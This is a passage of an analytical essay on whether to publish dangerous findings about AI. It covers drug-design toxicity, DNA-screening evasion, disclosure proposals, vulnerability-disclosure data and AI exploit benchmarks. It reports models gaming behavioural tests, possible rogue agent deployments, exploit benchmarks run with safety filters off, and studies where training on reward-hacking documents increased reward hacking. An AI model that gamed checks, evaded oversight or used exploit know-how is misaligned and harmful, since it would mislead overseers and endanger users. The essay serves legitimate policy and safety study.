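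Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reported that a computer model built to find new medicines had proposed thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic. They worked for a small American drug-discovery company and ran the experiment to prepare for a talk on how their technology could be misused. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited them to speak, so specialists in chemical defence heard about the result before it was published in a scientific journal. The company made none of the molecules, and the article outlined the work without printing the new structures.

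Nobody repaired the model because it had no flaw to repair. It did what its makers had built it to do, with a different aim. Urbina and colleagues proposed that developers offer such models through controlled online access, that scientists have a hotline for reporting suspected misuse, and that universities train students in the ethics of such work. These ideas are sensible, but none of them removes the danger the way a patch removes a software flaw. The researchers acknowledged that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

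Whether they were right to publish depends mainly on r. They reported that the experiment had taken little effort, which suggests that others would have thought of it soon, but readers also learned from this that the experiment was easy. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data but published the idea and drew a lot of attention to it. The benefit was that they warned other chemists who, like themselves, had given little thought to misuse. That warning has some value, but it is hard to identify anyone it made safer right away.

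The second case went better, largely because people could fix the problem. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025, *Science*) showed that this software missed some AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. The team, led by Microsoft researchers, worked only on computers and made none of the toxins.

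The researchers treated the discovery as computer security experts would treat a zero-day, a software flaw that its developers do not yet know about. Before publishing, they told the US government, DNA companies and the developers of the screening software, and spent months working confidentially with the developers on patches. When the paper appeared in October 2025, the patched tools caught on average about 97 per cent of the redesigned toxins that the team thought most likely to work, but missed the rest. The patches also do not help if a DNA company does not screen its orders.

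The team published the finding, the general approach and the results, but put the more dangerous data and code under managed access, which means that only vetted applicants can get them. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, checks who is applying and why, and the material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is. *Science*, like most journals, normally expects authors to share what others need to repeat their work, but it accepted this arrangement instead.

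This is Swire's information-sharing case with unusually helpful conditions. Only a handful of organisations wrote the screening software, the researchers could contact all of them privately, and an update reached the companies that used the software. In the calculation, u fell a long way before a could rise. The defenders patched a checkpoint that an attacker would probably have to pass, although the biology and the AI tools became no safer. Anyone deciding whether to publish a danger that cannot itself be fixed should therefore look for a checkpoint of this kind first.

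Managed access has its own drawbacks. Somebody has to vet applicants for as long as the material stays dangerous, and a cautious committee may turn away honest scientists from institutions it doesn't know. A single leak also ends the arrangement permanently. Developers face a similar choice when they decide how much access to give outside testers of an unreleased model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that testers who can see more of a model are less likely to miss a dangerous capability, though they could also leak what they learn or misuse the model. They think companies can manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire and records of who opened which file, as other industries do when they let auditors in.

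### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Wittmann and colleagues knew whom to call, but a developer who finds an unexpected capability in its model may not. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposed a permanent clearing house in the United States for reports of such capabilities. A dual-use capability is one that could cause serious harm but may also have good uses.

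The system would have finders, a coordinator and defenders. The finder, whoever notices the capability, could be the developer, an outside testing organisation, an independent researcher or a government laboratory. The finder would report it to the coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator would judge how serious each report is and pass the important ones to defenders, including the agencies responsible for the risk, other AI companies, and private organisations such as DNA companies. A lead agency for each kind of risk would organise the response. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out.

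O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer discovering, partway through training, that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA confirms the result while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies then use the model to find flaws in power stations and other infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

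According to the interviews behind the proposal, several things keep finders from reporting. Companies fear that the government will leak their secrets. Checking a capability can be illegal, for example if the only way to confirm that a model has designed a banned substance is to make it. Researchers who have no trusted place to send a report may post it online, where attackers can also read it. Definitions are also vague, and if companies cannot tell what they have to report, some will report everything to protect themselves and overwhelm the coordinator, while others will keep quiet because they are unsure that the law would protect them.

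The proposal was meant to build partly on an executive order that made developers report certain test results to the government, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Another problem is that a government housing the coordinator might prefer to use a new capability before warning anyone, because governments employ hackers too. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the United States could credibly signal to other countries that it does not intend to turn a capability into a weapon. Their example is the biological weapons convention, whose members must report to each other every year to show that their advanced biotechnology facilities are peaceful.

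The imaginary case also ends well because the rival needs a year to catch up and nobody leaks the secret in the meantime. Thousands of companies, most of them private, run American infrastructure, and each one the coordinator warns could leak the secret. Unlike Swire's military commander, who can give an order to a few people he trusts, the coordinator would have to choose between warning more companies and keeping the secret longer.

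## Whether publicity makes developers more careful

Patches and screening tools protect people from attackers who use AI, but they do much less if a developer trains a model it can't control and fails to notice. Researchers call this loss of control. Disclosure could reduce the risk if outsiders who know what a company is building spot its mistakes or press it to slow down.

But publicity could also make the danger worse. If a company announces that its model can do something new, rivals may hurry to match it and skip safety tests. People who want more openness have to show that this risk is small or that the benefits outweigh it.

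### News of a capability and the race it may start

In 2023 ARC Evals, which later became METR, was testing language model agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a task step by step. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the team should keep its findings private. Paul Christiano, who had founded the team's parent organisation, disagreed in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He wanted the team to publish its tests, the results, and descriptions of what agents did well and badly, even if this revealed ways to build slightly better agents.

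Christiano's main reason was that people who underestimate a model become careless. A company that thinks its model is weak won't spend much on protecting it from thieves. Even a cautious company may wrongly believe its model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust test results it shouldn't. Governments react mostly to dangerous capabilities, so they are unlikely to act on ones they haven't heard of. Christiano thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

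He thought disclosure did little harm, partly because the people racing hardest already know what models can do from working with them every day, and shortages of chips and trained scientists limit how much faster they can go. Officials and academics learn much more from published results. He also doubted that secrecy holds back ideas for long. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently thought of getting the model to reason in steps.

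Another part of his argument concerns timing. If extra investment speeds up AI by one day now, developers use up some easy improvements that they would otherwise have found later, so later progress is slower. Let c be the share of that day that comes back later. Let v be the value of a later day, when models are powerful and more people are working on the danger, compared with a day now. The net cost of the speed-up, in today's days, is

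1 − c × v.

For agents, Christiano guessed that c was 0.5 and v about 2, which makes the loss zero. But he thought any value of c from 0 to 0.9 was reasonable, and if c is 0, the world loses the whole day.

The value of c depends on how many easy improvements remain. Christiano thought it was high for agents because companies were investing much more in larger models than in agents, and he noted that c could be negative in fields with heavy investment. Agents have since become a main product of AI companies, so by his reasoning this part of the argument is weaker now. His point about who learns from published results doesn't depend on c.

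He was defending the publication of test results. The case for publishing research methods is much weaker, because a careless developer could gain a lot from learning how a rival trained its model but gains little from learning that the model scored well. One reader of his essay made about the same distinction, approving of published tests but not of published techniques for training the underlying model.

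Christiano now has a stake in the subject, because he has joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He still wants developers to share evidence about risk, and he asked the world to judge them all by behaviour outsiders can verify. One critic took his appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about AI companies.

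### A few dozen people deciding in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would cause an intense race, won by whoever cut corners on safety. He explained why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every intellectual task.

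Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because their leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. He thought they would still tell the White House, since a president who was also keeping the secret would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

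A group that small could easily miss something, and some failures are hard to catch because the model tries to hide them. Kokotajlo thinks missing even one such failure could be catastrophic. If the model did work as intended, the same group would control it and could use it to take over the government.

He answers the race objection by arguing that rivals are already going about as fast as they can. He compares AGI to the atomic bomb, which the Manhattan Project hid from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He expects China to find out what American companies are doing whether or not the American public does.

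The comparison fits American companies less well, because they presumably spy on each other less successfully than the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A rival's high scores could show them which line of research works and help them raise money to pursue it. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. Helping rivals catch up could do real harm if the leading company would have spent the extra months of its lead on safety, but the public loses much less if the company would have spent them getting further ahead.

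Openness can also make theft easier. A reader of Transformer's article on transparency complained that everyone wants accountability and early warnings without leaks to rivals or hostile states, which is hard to achieve. Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which companies keep their models' weights secret but publish much of the rest. Once models reached certain scores, companies would publish their best internal results. They would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use the internal models for safety work, under heavy monitoring. They would publish a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough) and let their employees criticise it in public without permission.

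Kokotajlo believes this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He accepts that it would let bad actors learn some things sooner, and that the same small group would still make the decisions. Outsiders could tell that group it was wrong, but they would need a regulator or a court to stop it.

### Evidence before standards

A regulator would need a standard to enforce, and none exists yet for loss of control. After several incidents in which models acted against their developers' wishes, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training, and people began to discuss how auditors could check promises like these. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this discussion is premature.

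Auditors need a precise claim and a way to test it. Cotra says that companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a behavioural test only because training taught it to game the test. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can so that readers can form their own views.

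She argues, in part, that competitors would learn from each other. Legal and social barriers make it hard for companies to share safety methods privately, so their researchers read each other's system cards, which rarely give enough detail to copy a safeguard. Scientists outside the companies could also help set standards, and they have less to gain from moving fast. And if investigators publish their evidence, readers can tell which ones are competent, so a company can't easily get away with hiring a friendly one.

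Outside reviewers can catch flaws in a developer's reports, as METR (2026) did with one of Anthropic's. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people inside the company used Opus 4.6. METR found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, though it agreed with that conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It expected Anthropic to revise the report, which is a much smaller change than revising a model or its safeguards.

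Much of this checking happened in private. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR also received a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. So the episode is better evidence for giving experts access than for disclosing to the public.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but didn't think the agents could have made one very hard to stop.

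The companies had no right to approve the final report, but each could redact its own information, and each could have left the project early without a public announcement. METR admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected some of its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. These choices weaken the pressure on the companies. Bommasani and colleagues expected careless companies to stand out once everyone published, but readers can't identify them if the investigator avoids comparisons.

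### Reports of risk instead of arguments for safety

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worries that people writing a safety case, whose job is to argue that a model is safe, will tend to look for reasons to believe it, especially if the company will carry on regardless. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish a risk report instead. It would give the strongest evidence for and against danger and identify where the evidence was too weak to rule out a risk. It would also cover past incidents and whether the company had kept its promises, but the company wouldn't have to say how large the risk was.

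Greenblatt considers the objection that requiring companies only to report what they know asks too little of them. A company could say that it found no compelling evidence of danger, even if only because it didn't look very hard. If it instead had to prove that its model was safe and couldn't, the natural conclusion would be that it should stop.

He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he expects that they would write bad safety cases if required to produce them, and that pointing out the flaws wouldn't provoke strong action. He would include the safety case in the risk report, alongside criticism of that case. Whether he is right depends on how people would react to a failed proof of safety compared with positive evidence of danger, and there has been little chance to find out.

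Renaming the document won't be enough. Anthropic called its February document a risk report, but in the section that METR reviewed, it argued that the risk was very low, as a developer would in a safety case.

Greenblatt also suggests a way to stop companies from using redactions to hide embarrassing facts. Each company would publish a redaction policy that allowed it to remove only trade secrets with little bearing on risk and, possibly, very dangerous details. Outside experts with no financial ties to the company would review the redactions and say publicly whether they followed the policy and whether they removed important evidence. The public would still have to trust these reviewers, but would not have to rely on the company alone. Because this would be expensive, Greenblatt is open to delaying the full version until AI can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times as fast, provided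 that companies start practising now.

### Publishing nearly everything

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed "total research transparency" as part of AI 2040, its plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Nearly all frontier AI research would become public immediately, including code, algorithms, experiments and training runs. The weights and much of the training data would stay inside guarded data centres, where anyone could pay to run experiments on unfinished models.

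To prevent theft of model weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte model, and anyone could inspect the published copy during that time.

This would help METR and other investigators. If they have to send a company a list of questions, they can ask only about dangers they already suspect, but if everything were public they could follow up anything that looked odd. The plan would also reduce what companies gain from risky research. Many researchers want models to keep reasoning in readable English so that people can check it. A company might give this up to build a better model than its rivals have, but it would have little reason to do so if they could copy the method immediately.

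Christiano and Kokotajlo argue that the race objection carries little weight because openness speeds up development only slightly. The AI Futures Project accepts that publication would help other developers catch up, and its plan relies on the agreement to limit how fast any of them can advance. Without such limits, publishing every method would help the least careful developers most.

Even with an agreement, secret projects could use the published methods. The AI Futures Project very roughly guesses that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under its proposal, compared with 47 per cent if researchers worked behind a security barrier and released redacted reports, and 14 per cent if nobody could leave or send anything out. It prefers full openness because it is more worried about bad regulation than about secret projects. Someone more worried about secret projects could accept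 the same estimates and choose secrecy.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a 2026 essay, argues that total research transparency would be very hard to monitor and can't work without a sweeping international agreement. It instead proposes a rule that could start in the United States alone. Any company that let its own staff use a new model would have to let researchers at rival companies use it too. Being first to build a model that speeds up AI research would then be less of an advantage, so companies would have less reason to rush. Rivals' safety teams could also look for faults the developer missed.

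Companies would probably resist. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool. Under the proposed rule, a company might give rivals a weakened model or charge them an absurdly high price. Even according to the essay, the proposal would probably speed up AI progress in the short term, because companies that had fallen behind could compete again.

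| Proposal | Material shared | Audience | Danger it guards against | Danger it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Capability tests, results and some details of agents | Everyone | Developers and governments underestimating models | More investment in faster AI |
| Kokotajlo | Internal scores and safety cases, plus monitored use of models | Everyone for the documents, outside researchers for the models | A few people making mistakes or seizing power in secret | Rivals and bad actors learning things sooner |
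| Cotra | Evidence behind outside investigations | Everyone | Standards that rest on judgements nobody can check | Leaks of trade secrets |
| Greenblatt | Risk reports with limited redactions | Everyone, with outside experts checking the redactions | One-sided arguments that a model is safe | Companies avoiding evidence that looks bad |
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research, but not weights | Everyone | Secret racing and badly informed regulation | Secret projects using the methods |
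| Internal model transparency | Use of internal models | Rival companies | One company running away with the lead | Slower companies rejoining the race |

### When pressure pushes the wrong way

Companies that have to publish bad findings may avoid looking for them. Greenblatt worries that employees would share less evidence of risk with each other if it might end up in a public report. Total research transparency could make this worse, because a company that couldn't hide an embarrassing result might prefer not to run the experiment. Letting outsiders run their own tests is a partial remedy, since the company has less control over what they look for.

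Alarming news could also make the public want faster progress. A voter who learns that a model could help win a war may want a slowdown, or may want their own country to develop such models first. Kokotajlo imagines a company telling the president that its technology is so dangerous and powerful that they must keep it from China. The same warning could persuade voters to support more secrecy.

Even when publicity pushes developers to be more careful, it may achieve little if it falls on one company at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic did slow some of their training in 2026, but they had seen their own models misbehave and might have slowed down without any publicity. About 1,400 employees of frontier developers have signed a letter, quoted in *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, saying that companies are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right,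 publicity will probably do more good by persuading legislators to restrain every developer at once than by shaming any one of them.

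## Measured effects of publishing dangerous details

Nobody has measured how much publicity speeds up a race between AI companies, so both sides of that argument rely on guesses. There is better data on software flaws. Since the early 2000s, researchers have counted attacks that exploit these flaws, and more recently they have given AI agents different amounts of information about the same flaw to see how much each piece helps.

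### How software makers and attackers respond

People who publish a software flaw before a patch exists often say they do it to make the software maker hurry, and this seems to work. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang collected flaws from a public database and from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that warns software makers and the public about them. In the final version of their study, published in 2010, they found that a maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once the flaw was public.

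Publicity about a flaw can push a software company to act, perhaps partly to protect its market value. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, cite evidence that software companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products. But fixing one flaw costs a company much less than delaying a new AI model, so AI developers may well respond less.

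Arora and colleagues also measured how attackers respond. Victims often miss attacks or don't report them, so the researchers used recordings from 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They picked 328 known flaws at random and searched the recordings for traffic that matched known attacks on those flaws. The recordings covered nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003.

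Publishing a flaw added about 0.74 attacks a day on each decoy, with a standard error of 0.33, compared with flaws that stayed secret over the same period. A regression that compared each flaw with itself over time gave a smaller increase of about 0.11. Both estimates are positive, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The effect of a patch is even less clear. In the simple comparison, releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public cut attacks by 0.48 a day. In the regression it raised them by 0.17 a day, and in a third model, which accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, it lowered them again. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, the data probably can't settle whether patching a public flaw increases or reduces attacks.

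The timing of first attacks suggests that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published if a patch was available, and 40 days after if there was none. Arora and colleagues think attackers studied the patches to learn how the flaws worked. Makers may also have been quickest to patch the flaws that were easiest to attack.

Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few frequently attacked ones could have driven the results. Decoys also miss intruders who target a particular organisation. The study counts attempted attacks, which don't harm computers that already have the patch, so attacks could increase after publication even as the number of victims falls.

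In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared security flaws published in full immediately with flaws disclosed through limited channels. They report that full disclosure made a first attack more likely on any given day and spread attacks to a larger share of possible targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks stayed the same, but they came earlier in the flaw's life and stopped sooner.

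Earlier attacks are worse for most defenders because fewer of them have installed the patch by then. The comparison is imperfect because the people who found the flaws chose how to disclose them. Someone who publishes everything at once may be angry with a slow software maker, or may think that criminals already know about the flaw. The result still supports telling the maker first, but not permanent secrecy, which the study didn't test.

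### How often two people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people independently find the same flaw, and their estimates differ by a factor of about three.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined data on more than 200 zero-day flaws and their exploits, many of which were still unknown to the public. It estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of such a stockpile within a year. The average exploit stayed useful for almost seven years. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in software such as web browsers and Android, and estimated that between 15 and 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

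The two estimates are based on different kinds of flaws. People who collect exploits want flaws that nobody else will find, whereas a browser's records contain every reported flaw, including those that are easy to find. Both estimates are probably too low, because a criminal or a spy agency that rediscovers a flaw doesn't report it. In the honeypot study, there were 153 cases in which attackers attacked a flaw during a recording period, and in 37 of them the flaw was still secret.

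In the worked example of 1,000 organisations that share a flaw, assume that publication leads to an attack 80 per cent of the time. If rediscovery would lead to an attack 5.7 per cent of the time without publication, publishing immediately does less harm than silence only if about 930 organisations patch before the attack. If rediscovery would lead to an attack 20 per cent of the time, only about 750 need to patch.

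A small test supports the idea that AI will make rediscovery more common. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) set AI agents to look for new flaws in the latest versions of 431 open-source projects. The researchers confirmed seven flaws found by agents running GPT-4.1 and 22 found by agents running the newer GPT-5. Four flaws were found by both, so the GPT-5 agents rediscovered more than half of the flaws the GPT-4.1 agents had found.

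Seven flaws is a tiny sample, and both models ran in the same agent software with the same instructions, which would make them search in similar places. But attackers and defenders who buy the same models will also search in similar places. In a related test, agents came across nine previously unknown flaws that had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days, so models may find flaws that people have missed for years.

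### The shrinking gap between patch and attack

The first attacks on newly published flaws now come much sooner than they did in 2003. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates break-ins, tracks the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023, according to Mandiant's *How Low Can You Go?* (2024).

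The five-day average leaves out flaws that attackers used before a patch existed. These made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws that Mandiant studied for 2023, and attackers did not get the idea for them from publication. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody attacked, which are the majority. An organisation may therefore have much longer than five days to install most patches and no time at all for a few, and it won't know which patches are urgent.

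Mandiant's figures predate the AI models that are best at writing exploits. In laboratory tests in 2026, successful attempts by the strongest models took less than an hour on average.

### Telling an AI agent more or less about a flaw

Researchers can isolate the effect of information by running the same AI agent on the same flaw twice and changing only the information it is given. This effect is hard to isolate in records of real attacks, because other things also change when a flaw becomes public.

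Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested whether an AI agent could exploit 15 flaws, mostly in open-source web software, with and without descriptions of them. Most of the flaws were public and listed in a standard catalogue, which typically describes what is wrong but doesn't explain how to attack it. Given the descriptions, an agent running GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws in at least one of five attempts. Without them, it exploited one.

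That difference is enormous but easy to overstate, because the test covered only fifteen flaws, and the success rate with descriptions drops from 87 to 40 per cent if every attempt counts instead of the best of five. The agent could also search the web, so the researchers didn't fully control what information it had. Without the description, GPT-4 correctly identified a third of the flaws but exploited only one, so the descriptions seem to have helped it exploit flaws as well as find them.

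The public description of each flaw was very useful to someone with GPT-4, which is now a very old model. The nine weaker models in the experiment, including GPT-3.5, failed on every flaw even with the description.

CyberGym is a much larger test, with 1,507 flaws that developers had already patched in 188 open-source projects. The agent must reproduce each flaw by creating an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the patched one. This is well short of an attack, because a crash shows that the flaw is real but doesn't give anyone control of the computer. Even so, human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report.

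The task has four versions. The first and hardest gives the agent only the program's code. The second adds a short written description of the flaw. The third adds a crash trace, a record of the functions that were running when the program failed, which shows the agent roughly where to look. The fourth adds the patch and the repaired code.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent running GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5 per cent of 1,507 software flaws when given only the code, and 9.4 per cent (141) when also given a description of the flaw. The descriptions, with a median length of only 24 words, made the agent almost three times as successful. The crash trace and the patch each helped a great deal more.

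Each version includes everything in the one before, so the test measures how much a patch adds for an agent that already has the description and the trace. A real attacker often starts with only the patch. The result could also be distorted if the model had read about the flaws during training. To check for this, Wang and colleagues compared flaws from before and after each model's training data ended, and found no statistically significant difference.

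Two benchmarks from May 2026 go further by requiring agents to produce a working exploit. They show what agents can do with a given amount of information, but they don't vary that amount.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could exploit 898 patched flaws in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. The agents got a description of each flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the patch. With two hours per flaw and the usual security defences switched off, Anthropic's Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 exploited 15 with the same information.

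The researchers then repeated the successful attempts with standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These defences work even if nobody knows about the particular flaw, so they are especially valuable when a warning comes late or not at all.

Access to a suitable model also mattered. The companies had turned off their safety filters for the main experiment. When the researchers turned OpenAI's filters back on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 under the standard instructions, usually before the agent had done anything. An attacker with all the details but no suitable model would have failed, at least by that route.

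In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models the patch and a short description for each of 41 flaws in V8. They left the normal defences on and recorded how far each model got, on a scale from running the faulty code to taking control of the program. Almost every model reached the faulty code on almost every flaw, which Lee and Brumley attributed mostly to reading the patch. Beyond that stage, the models' results soon diverged. Mythos Preview took full control of the program using 18 of the 41 flaws. None of the eight models then available to the public did so in the main test, although GPT-5.5 succeeded once running in OpenAI's own coding tool, at a cost of $17.80.

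| Information given to the agent | Test and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Reproduced 3.5 per cent of 1,507 flaws |
| Code and description | CyberGym, GPT-4.1 | Reproduced 9.4 per cent of 1,507 flaws |
| No description | Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Exploited 1 of 15 flaws |
| Description | Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 | Exploited 13 of 15 flaws |
| Description and triggering input, defences off | ExploitGym, Mythos Preview | Exploited 157 of 898 flaws |
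| Description and patch, defences on | ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | Took full control with 18 of 41 flaws |

The patch could explain much of the gap between the last two rows or almost none of it, because the two benchmarks also differ in other ways. With defences on and no patch, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 flaws, or 9 per cent. With defences on and the patch, it took control with 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench. ExploitGym included many crashes found by automated testing, some of which may be impossible to exploit, and it gave the model one attempt instead of three.

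Anthropic helped produce both sets of results. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company ran its own models on ExploitBench and passed the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. It also ran Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. Cheng and colleagues write that every model in ExploitGym got identical prompts, but the researchers who built the benchmark report that Mythos Preview had an extra file of instructions. Only one AI judge assessed its successes, while two assessed those of most other models. None of this is likely to explain a gap as large as 157 to 15, though it might matter for the much smaller gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

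The obvious next experiment is to give the strongest models less information, which ExploitGym allows because researchers can withhold the description, the triggering input and the patch separately. The published results include no such comparison, so the only clean measurements of what information adds come from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It's hard to know whether the effect has grown or shrunk since, because a better model can do more with a patch but also needs it less.

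Some results hint that AI agents need the details less. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 broke in another 90 times, and Mythos Preview another 69 times, by using a different flaw from the one it had been given. Sometimes the agent dismissed the assigned flaw as useless and searched for another. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview produced a reliable exploit for a flaw where every public exploit depended partly on luck. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the person who wrote one of those exploits, but they had dropped it as too complicated. Withholding the details of one flaw does little to stop an attacker who can find and exploit others.

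### What a patch gives away

A patch has to change the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions of a program can see where the flaw was. In CyberGym, the median patch changed seven lines in a single file, which is a very small area to search when the median program had almost 400,000 lines.

Software makers often keep other details back, but the patch can reveal them. Google doesn't publish the inputs that its automated testing uses to crash V8. Wang and colleagues needed such inputs for ExploitGym and recovered them from the tests that V8's developers had published with the patches. Developers write these tests to make sure an old flaw doesn't return. Lee and Brumley also noticed that many patches come with a test that gives an attacker a starting point.

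Makers of open-source software could wait a few weeks after releasing a patch to publish these tests, which would cause them little trouble. They can't hide the patch itself, and shouldn't want to. Attackers can learn about the flaw by studying the released patch, which leaves everyone who hasn't installed it exposed, so the danger depends mainly on how fast users install it.

Many users are slow to act on security warnings. Arora and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Eric Rescorla, who found that a large share of users still hadn't taken adequate precautions weeks after a warning. Automatic updates have greatly reduced this delay for browsers and phones, but much less for hospital equipment and factory controls. Shared code adds another delay because V8 also runs in Microsoft's Edge browser and in chat programs such as Slack and Discord, and each company has to release its own update after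 the repair appears in V8's public code.

Attackers with good AI models will use these delays. Mythos Preview's successful attempts in ExploitGym took 55 minutes on average, and GPT-5.5's took about 50 minutes and cost about $23 each. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

These laboratory times still understate how long a real attack would take. Lee and Brumley warn against treating ExploitBench scores as rates of real attacks, because an attacker also has to avoid detection and deal with computers whose exact software version is unknown. The model would also have to select a flaw worth exploiting, whereas the benchmarks specify one in advance.

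Some patches also fail. While checking CyberGym's results, Wang and colleagues found 18 that hadn't completely removed the flaw, including one in a program's latest version. Such a patch shows attackers where to look and leaves users exposed, while those who have installed it think they are safe. Testing patches before release is probably one of the most useful things defenders could do with the same agents.

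### Teaching models to misbehave by writing about it

Reporting a model's misbehaviour could also make later models behave slightly worse. Language models learn from public text, some of which describes AI systems that cheat, lie or resist their developers. A model trained on many such descriptions might come to treat this as normal behaviour for an AI.

In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training models on descriptions of reward hacking makes them more likely to do it. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The researchers wrote two sets of artificial documents, one claiming that Anthropic's model Claude often did this and the other that it never did. The documents discussed the behaviour without giving examples. Models trained on the first set became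 more likely to hack rewards, but further training of the kind companies use to make models helpful and safe removed the most severe behaviour.

For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), and varied how much of the training text was about AI behaving badly or well. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the models behave noticeably worse, but those about good behaviour had a much larger effect, cutting the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Later safety training weakened these differences but didn't remove them.

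Researchers have produced this effect in the laboratory by deliberately adding a lot of text on one subject. System cards are a tiny share of ordinary training text. A hundred cards of 100,000 words each would total 10 million words, or one millionth of the 10 trillion words a large model may train on. News stories and online arguments about the cards could multiply that share many times over, but the training text would still include decades of science fiction about robots that kill people.

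Developers can also leave their own system cards out of the training text, or add more writing about AI that behaves well, which seems to help more. Hiding reports of misbehaviour from the public would give up a lot and do very little to protect future models.

### Announcing a general capability

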